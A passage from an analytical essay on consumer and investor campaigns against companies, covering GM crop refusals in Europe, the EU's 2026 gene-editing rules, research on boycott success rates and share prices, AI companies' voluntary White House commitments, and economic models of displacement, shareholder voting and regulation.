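Mohorčich gives figures for the area planted with GM crops through 2016. The next figure comes from AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025), and the latest from AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). Developing countries had 57 percent of the area in 2024, according to *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) by ISAAA, an organization that promotes the technology.

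The campaign probably slowed the spread of GM food crops around the world, but not that of the main feed and fiber crops. The total therefore does not show that the campaign failed outside Europe. Critics at the French organization Inf'OGM point out that GM crops cover only 4.2 percent of the world's farmland and that nearly all of them belong to four species (Inf'OGM's *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*). Mohorčich also notes that farmers plant GM crops less widely than most experts expected in the 1990s. Some governments in poor countries stayed cautious because their exporters feared losing European customers.

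### Whether the result was safer

Approved GM foods do not appear to be riskier to eat than conventional ones. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached that conclusion in 2016 after reviewing the research on crops then on sale. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded and found that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. In terms of food safety, the supermarkets gave their customers little or no extra protection.

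Some of the refusals may have done harm. Farmers who planted NewLeaf potatoes could spray less against the Colorado potato beetle, and those who went back to ordinary potatoes had to control it some other way. NewLeaf covered only about 50,000 acres at its peak, so the reduction in insecticide was modest, but it might have grown if McDonald's and the others had kept buying. Potatoes that resist late blight could also have reduced fungicide use.

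Campaigners replied that insects could become resistant to Bt. A Bt plant produces the toxin all the time, so it exposes more insects to it, and those that can survive multiply. Inf'OGM cites a scientific article reporting 43 cases of insects that had become resistant. NewLeaf's benefits might have faded unless farmers had planted enough ordinary potatoes nearby to keep susceptible insects alive. Resistance would also hurt organic growers, who use Bt as a spray.

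Herbicide tolerance is easier to criticize, because the trait is meant to let farmers spray weedkiller over a growing crop. Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at Berkeley who once worked for an agrichemical company, told Chemistry World that many GM crops had increased herbicide and insecticide use. Maurice Moloney, who then ran the British research institute Rothamsted, told the magazine that the technology had reduced pesticide use and improved soil. Both can be right about different crops. Stopping the wheat may have spared some fields extra Roundup, but stopping the potato probably led to more insecticide use.

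Many opponents feared that modified genes would spread to wild plants and neighboring farms, and that patents would make farmers depend on a few corporations for seed, more than they feared the food was unsafe to eat. Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, argue that activists and industry judged the technology by different values, and that the activists were not simply against science. They also think the companies' exaggerated promises helped the opposition. A campaigner who wanted to limit corporate control of seed could reasonably count the European refusal as a success even if every GM soybean was safe. But Monsanto kept selling patented seed elsewhere, so its power shrank mostly in Europe.

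European supermarkets did find another way to push farming in a direction that both sides might call safer. In 1997 a group of large chains adopted common rules for growers that called for fewer pesticides and resistant varieties. Levidow and Bijman found that such demands encouraged research into pest-resistant seeds bred without genetic modification. Aviko, a Dutch potato processor, had joined one of these breeding programs. These customers helped redirect research as well as stop a product, partly because they told suppliers what they wanted instead.

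### Europe's 2026 rules on gene-edited plants

Gene editing, which became much easier after 2012, changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to separate rules for gene-edited plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the law's two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies as NGT-1, the law treats it like any conventional crop. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and approval under the GMO rules.

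Parliament insisted on an exception that preserves much of what the campaigners of the 1990s won. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the change, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*. Those were the two main traits of the first GM crops, and European restrictions on them have lasted more than a quarter of a century. The same article lists disease-resistant potatoes among the products gene editing could offer. BASF had made such potatoes by older methods but abandoned them in 2012.

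Thirty European farm and food organizations welcomed the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques (ISAAA, *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation*, 2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and plant breeders. Patents remain a point of dispute. The new rules do not cover farm animals or microorganisms.

The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so European shops are unlikely to sell much NGT-1 food before 2028. Shoppers may then find it harder to pressure supermarkets than they did in 1999. Levidow and Bijman report that many companies removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label them. Food from NGT-1 plants should need no GM label, so a supermarket that wants to refuse it will have to ask its suppliers how they bred their crops.

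## What studies of many campaigns find, and the economics of displacement

Most companies that face a boycott concede nothing, although Britain's main supermarkets gave up genetically modified ingredients in little more than a year. Researchers estimate that between a quarter and a little over a third of boycotted companies concede something, based mostly on boycotts that national newspapers covered. The benefit of a concession also depends on how much of the abandoned work other companies take over.

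### How often boycotts win a concession

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, has made several counts of campaign outcomes. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a summary by King's business school quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

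Other figures are lower. King's slides, *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021), give 25 percent for the same study. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives about 25 percent for King's later study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies. The difference may come from what researchers counted, because one boycott can target several companies and researchers often drop companies with missing financial records.

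Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of news coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that managers fear for the company's reputation more than for its revenue. In March 2026, OpenAI rewrote part of its Pentagon contract within days although most ChatGPT users had stayed, which fits this explanation. Shell's heavy losses at German filling stations in 1995 were unusual.

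Companies with strong reputations felt more able to ignore demands, but boycotts against them received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts against companies not on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms. In 2011 King therefore advised highly regarded companies to concede early. King was less sure in later remarks to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, suggesting that companies might do better to wait because so many boycotts now compete for attention. If so, the success rate from 1990 to 2005 may overstate how often campaigns succeed today.

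These counts also provide little evidence about research. Religious objections prompted 23 percent of the boycotts in King's 2011 study, racial discrimination 13 percent and environmental concerns 11 percent. Only 9 percent concerned problems with a consumer product. A concession could be as simple as canceling an advertisement, as Toyota did in 2001 when Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to a commercial showing a Black man with a Toyota logo on a tooth. Toyota also promised to increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35 percent, but neither step required its engineers to build anything differently.

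### What protests do to share prices

King's slides also cite a 2007 study with the sociologist Sarah Soule, which found that protests lower share prices. King and Soule collected 342 protests against listed companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. To separate the effect of a protest from ordinary market movements, they calculated an "abnormal return":

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

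They estimated the expected return from how closely the company's shares had followed the market over the previous 239 days. If a stock that normally moves in line with the market rises 1 percent while the market rises 2 percent, its abnormal return is −1 percent.

King and Soule added up these daily differences from 20 days before each protest, since investors often hear about one in advance, to five days after it. On average, shares ended up about 1 percent lower than expected. The drop was only 0.4 percent after they excluded protests that coincided with other important news, such as a lawsuit or an earnings report.

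Investors responded to the subject of a protest more than to its size. Returns after protests about labor or consumer issues were four to six percentage points lower than those after other protests, while the number of marchers and the number of groups made no significant difference. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further loss of about a tenth of a percent. Companies that had received heavy coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors learned little from the protest. Large AI companies are in the news every day, so another protest may not surprise their investors.

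King's 2011 study found that shares of boycotted companies fell by half a percent after the announcement and by another 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. The daily figure doesn't prove that coverage caused the losses, since reporters also write more about companies already in trouble. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), Baron judged earlier research on boycotts and share prices largely inconclusive.

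### Answering a boycott with good works

A company can also respond to criticism by changing the subject. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about charity, the environment, education and other good works from companies that faced boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Across 221 pairings of a company with a boycott, the average number of these releases rose from 2.42 in the six months before the boycott to 3.37 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott.

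McDonnell and King paired each boycotted company with one of similar size and reputation that had issued about as many press releases about good works but faced no boycott. In the comparison group, the average number of these releases fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4. This makes it unlikely that companies were just publishing more good news over time. Among the boycotted companies, each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with 12 percent more of these releases.

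The new press releases were no longer than the old ones, and the companies were no more likely to announce donations or to give larger amounts. McDonnell and King measured what companies said, so they cannot tell whether the companies did more good or only publicized more of the good they did. Either way, a company could appear responsive without changing the practice that had caused the complaint. An AI company criticized for one product might likewise announce a grant for safety research on something else, and critics could mistake the grant for a change in the company's research.

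Highly regarded companies that had already issued many such press releases before a boycott were less likely to issue a large number in response. McDonnell and King think their managers believed that earlier good works would protect them from attack.

### The boycotts that newspapers missed

All these studies depend on newspapers, which leave out campaigns that nobody noticed. McDonnell and King describe one boycott that newspapers did cover, though less than the Toyota boycott. In 1996, the American String Teachers Association called for a boycott of Burger King because a commercial made cello players look nerdy. McDonnell and King assume that companies probably ignored the boycotts that received no coverage.

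Studies that rely on newspaper reports could greatly overstate how often boycotts succeed. Nobody knows how many boycotts go unreported, but suppose, as a hypothetical example, that newspapers report 100 boycotts, of which 25 win a concession, and miss 400 others, of which eight do. A researcher who reads the papers would find a success rate of 25 percent, while the true rate would be 33 out of 500, or less than 7 percent.

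Newspapers also miss some successes. A supermarket buyer may persuade a supplier in a private meeting to change an ingredient, or a company may give in before campaigners announce anything. The reported rate therefore applies only to conflicts that became public.

### How AI companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies meant to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 items and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. A company scored one point for each item with good enough evidence and zero for each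 item without it.

| Company | Items with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53 percent. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work on advanced AI. Companies did best on labeling or tracing AI-generated sound and images, partly because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to several that made no products that generate either.

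The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy of it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores fit 17. Companies also did badly on inviting outsiders to report flaws, where the average was 34 percent and eight scored zero. That is harder to excuse, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, but if it offers rewards for finding flaws, it has every reason to advertise the rewards.

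A company that kept its promise may still get a low score if it published nothing about the work. Scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of the commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but doing so also helps market them.

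Some promises were too vague to score confidently. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on only 76 percent before discussing the rest. One item asked companies to "advance AI safety research" without saying how much research or on what. The July 2023 version also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then available. In September, the White House changed the threshold for new signatories to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

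Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, name the companies they apply to, and require a public report on what each company did, perhaps after six months. Campaigners could ask for the same terms. A promise to spend a stated amount on a specific research problem and publish the results by a set date would be much easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously.

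### Calculating displacement

Even a promise that a company keeps perfectly may achieve little if its competitors take over the work. A simple formula describes this:

net reduction = amount withdrawn × (1 − share that others replace)

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each company supplies a tenth of a market of 1,000 units a year, then stops selling. One has several close rivals, while the other makes something that customers cannot easily get elsewhere.

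| | Company with close rivals | Company without a close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Units withdrawn | 100 | 100 |
| Share that others replace | 90% | 20% |
| Units replaced | 90 | 20 |
| Net reduction | 10 | 80 |
| Reduction in the whole market | 1% | 8% |

Campaigners would probably celebrate both decisions equally, though one reduces the disputed activity eight times as much as the other. They could not tell the difference from market share alone. They would also need to know how quickly customers could switch, whether rivals had spare capacity and how well the replacement worked. Palantir's takeover of Maven suggests that others replaced nearly all the work Google gave up.

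The reduction is larger while customers are still looking for a replacement. If the company with close rivals leaves in January and its customers need six months to switch, they go without 50 units in the first half of the year. Rivals then replace 90 percent of the 50 units the company would have supplied in the second half, so the net reduction is 55 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. The Pentagon needed several months to move most of its classified work from Claude to other models, so Anthropic's refusal may have had a larger effect at first than it does now.

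The formula treats every unit as equally harmful, which may be wrong. Suppose each replacement unit does 20 percent more harm because the new supplier takes fewer precautions. The company with close rivals removes 100 units of harm, but the 90 replacement units add 108, leaving the public slightly worse off. Microsoft's president made this argument about facial recognition, and Google's managers made a similar one about military AI. It holds only if the remaining suppliers are less careful and the company that stays uses its position to prevent some harm.

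Redesigning a product usually causes less displacement than refusing to sell it. When Microsoft reduced its error rate for darker-skinned women, its customers had no reason to leave. But a safety feature that annoys customers does cause displacement. If a chatbot company bars teenagers from open-ended chat and 40 percent of them move to a similar service without limits, the rule reduces their use of such chatbots by only 60 percent.

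### Why other buyers weaken a boycott

The share that others replace also depends on prices. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models this with firms that can each be "dirty" or "clean". A dirty firm harms the public by an amount *h*, which it can prevent at a cost *d*. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society when *h* is greater than *d*.

Some people in the model care about strangers, but less than about themselves. The strength of that concern is λ (lambda), so someone with a λ of 0.1 values a dollar of benefit to others as much as ten cents of their own money.

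When some consumers boycott dirty goods, the price of those goods falls and other consumers buy more of them. The number of firms that become clean is:

clean firms = θN − (d/t) × θ(1 − θ)

*N* is the number of firms and θ (theta) is the share of consumers who join the boycott. The slope of the demand curve, *t*, is large when buyers respond little to price. Without the second half of the formula, a boycott by 30 percent of consumers would make 30 percent of firms clean. The second half subtracts the effect of buyers who take advantage of the lower price.

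Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 firms, 30 percent of consumers join the boycott, and *d*/*t* is 50. The number of clean firms is then 30 − 50 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5, so other buyers undo 35 percent of the boycott's effect. If 60 percent of consumers join, 48 firms become clean and other buyers undo only 20 percent. A larger boycott loses a smaller share of its effect to displacement because fewer people remain to buy the cheaper goods. A higher cleanup cost increases displacement.

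People in the model also have to decide whether joining a boycott is worth what they give up. Broccardo and colleagues show that no boycott can last unless some consumers have a λ of at least three-quarters of *d*/*h*. If a dirty firm does $100 million of harm (*h*) and could prevent it for $60 million (*d*), those consumers must value a dollar of benefit to strangers as much as at least 45 cents of their own money, and few people are that generous with every purchase.

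Boycotts can also do damage. A committed group of boycotters may push some firms to clean up even when doing so costs more than the harm it prevents. This could have happened when food companies rejected an insect-resistant potato if, as seems likely, farmers then sprayed more insecticide.

### What consumers say and what they buy

In a 2020 survey that Broccardo and colleagues cite, 38 percent of Americans said they were boycotting at least one company, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Shopping records suggest that most such boycotts are small or brief. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes research by Danye Wang, an accounting professor there, on store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. Wang found that consumers' efforts to make companies more socially conscious rarely succeeded,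 because shopping habits are hard to change. Wang thinks shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power.

People who answer the survey may be telling the truth, since someone can boycott a company they rarely bought from, or give up one product and keep buying others. An AI user can also delete an app in anger and reinstall it a month later. The nearly fourfold jump in ChatGPT uninstalls on one Saturday is therefore weak evidence of how many people would give up a better or cheaper assistant for a safer one. A company deciding whether to pay for safety research could find out by offering customers a more private or more cautious version at a higher price.

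Boycotters also have trouble keeping their word. Once a boycott has persuaded some firms to clean up, each participant can save money by going back to the dirty product without anyone noticing. Managers who expect this have less reason to give in.

Business customers can make more believable threats because others can see what they do. In June 2020 the consumer goods company Unilever announced that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter in the United States for the rest of the year, citing hate speech and divisive content. Anyone could check whether its ads were gone. A hospital group or bank could put similar pressure on an AI company by making an external audit a condition of its contract. The AI company would then know what it had to do to keep the sale, which it cannot learn from a canceled subscription.

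### Investors' votes and workers' refusals

Shareholders do better than consumers in the same model because each bears only a small share of the cleanup cost. Suppose one million people own equal shares in the firm that could prevent $100 million of harm for $60 million. If the firm cleans up, each shareholder loses $60 and society gains a net $40 million. A shareholder who values a stranger's dollar at only a tenth of a cent values that gain at $40,000, far more than the $60 loss, and votes to clean up. A majority of slightly unselfish shareholders is therefore enough to produce the best result for society. But if most shareholders care only about money, voting achieves nothing and a boycott may work better.

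Real votes are less powerful than those in the model, where they bind the company, because they seldom do so in practice and founders such as Google's can outvote everyone else. Most investors also own shares through funds, whose managers may not know what these investors want, though some funds have started asking them or letting them vote. Even so, the share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority of shareholder votes rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in 2021.

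The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the harm. Voters who don't know how large it is can't tell which outcome is best for society. At Amazon in 2019, a proposal to study facial recognition's effects won far more votes than a proposal to ban selling it to governments. Most shareholders may have been indifferent to the harm, but many of those who voted for the study were probably unsure how large it was. The problem is worse for military AI, because its supporters and critics disagree on whether it increases or reduces civilian deaths.

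Workers can also boycott an employer, and Broccardo and colleagues expect this to work better than a consumer boycott when skilled workers are hard to replace. If one employer dominates a labor market and enough workers refuse to join it while it stays dirty, they can make it clean up without ending up worse off. Google's employees were closer to that position in 2018 than in 2026.

### When a regulator may step in

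Public officials may change what a boycott achieves. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest between a company, activists who can start a boycott, and a government that can impose rules. The company can regulate itself at any point. Delay is harmful, so each side hopes another will act before it has to.

If the government is unlikely to act, the company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott. Activists gain from being able to boycott, and the company loses. When the government is active, the company regulates itself to avoid stricter public rules. In that case the company benefits from private bargaining and the activists do worse. Self-regulation saves the government the expense of making and enforcing rules, but it can delay them.

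This is a reason to be cautious about concessions companies make while legislators are debating a bill. One day after two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for them. The decision protected some teenagers sooner than a law could have, but if it had persuaded Congress to drop the bill, competitors could still have served the same teenagers. The model leaves out the possibility that a company will want regulation because it would bind competitors too, as DuPont eventually did with the treaty on CFCs.

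### When the business changes hands

A company can also satisfy campaigners by selling the part of its business that they object to. Campaigners boycotted General Electric from 1986 to 1993 over its work on nuclear weapons. In November 1992, the company agreed to sell its aerospace business, which included military work, to Martin Marietta, a large defense contractor. The sale closed in April 1993, and the campaigners then ended the boycott. They had helped make the business an embarrassment for a company that also sold light bulbs and refrigerators to households. But General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell, because military budgets were shrinking after the Cold War and defense companies were merging.

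When General Electric sold the business to Martin Marietta, the share that others replace in the displacement formula was close to 100 percent from the first day, because the buyer took over the factories, staff and contracts together. The new owner may also be harder to influence. Shoppers could boycott General Electric's light bulbs, but they bought nothing from Martin Marietta. A researcher counting concessions could still record the sale as a success.

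Broccardo and colleagues explain how a takeover can undo a change that shareholders have won. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays dirty and $80 million if it cleans up, and its shareholders have voted to clean up. A buyer who cares only about profit offers $90 million and warns that anyone who refuses will get a lower price if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder knows that one refusal will not stop the sale, so even those who voted to clean up accept the offer. The buyer then reverses the decision and gains $10 million.

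The seller or a court can sometimes prevent this by writing conditions into the sale. An AI company could require the buyer to keep its age limits or continue its safety research, with a penalty for stopping. Such terms would probably lower the price, so a seller that needs money, such as the bankrupt Character.AI, has little reason to offer them.
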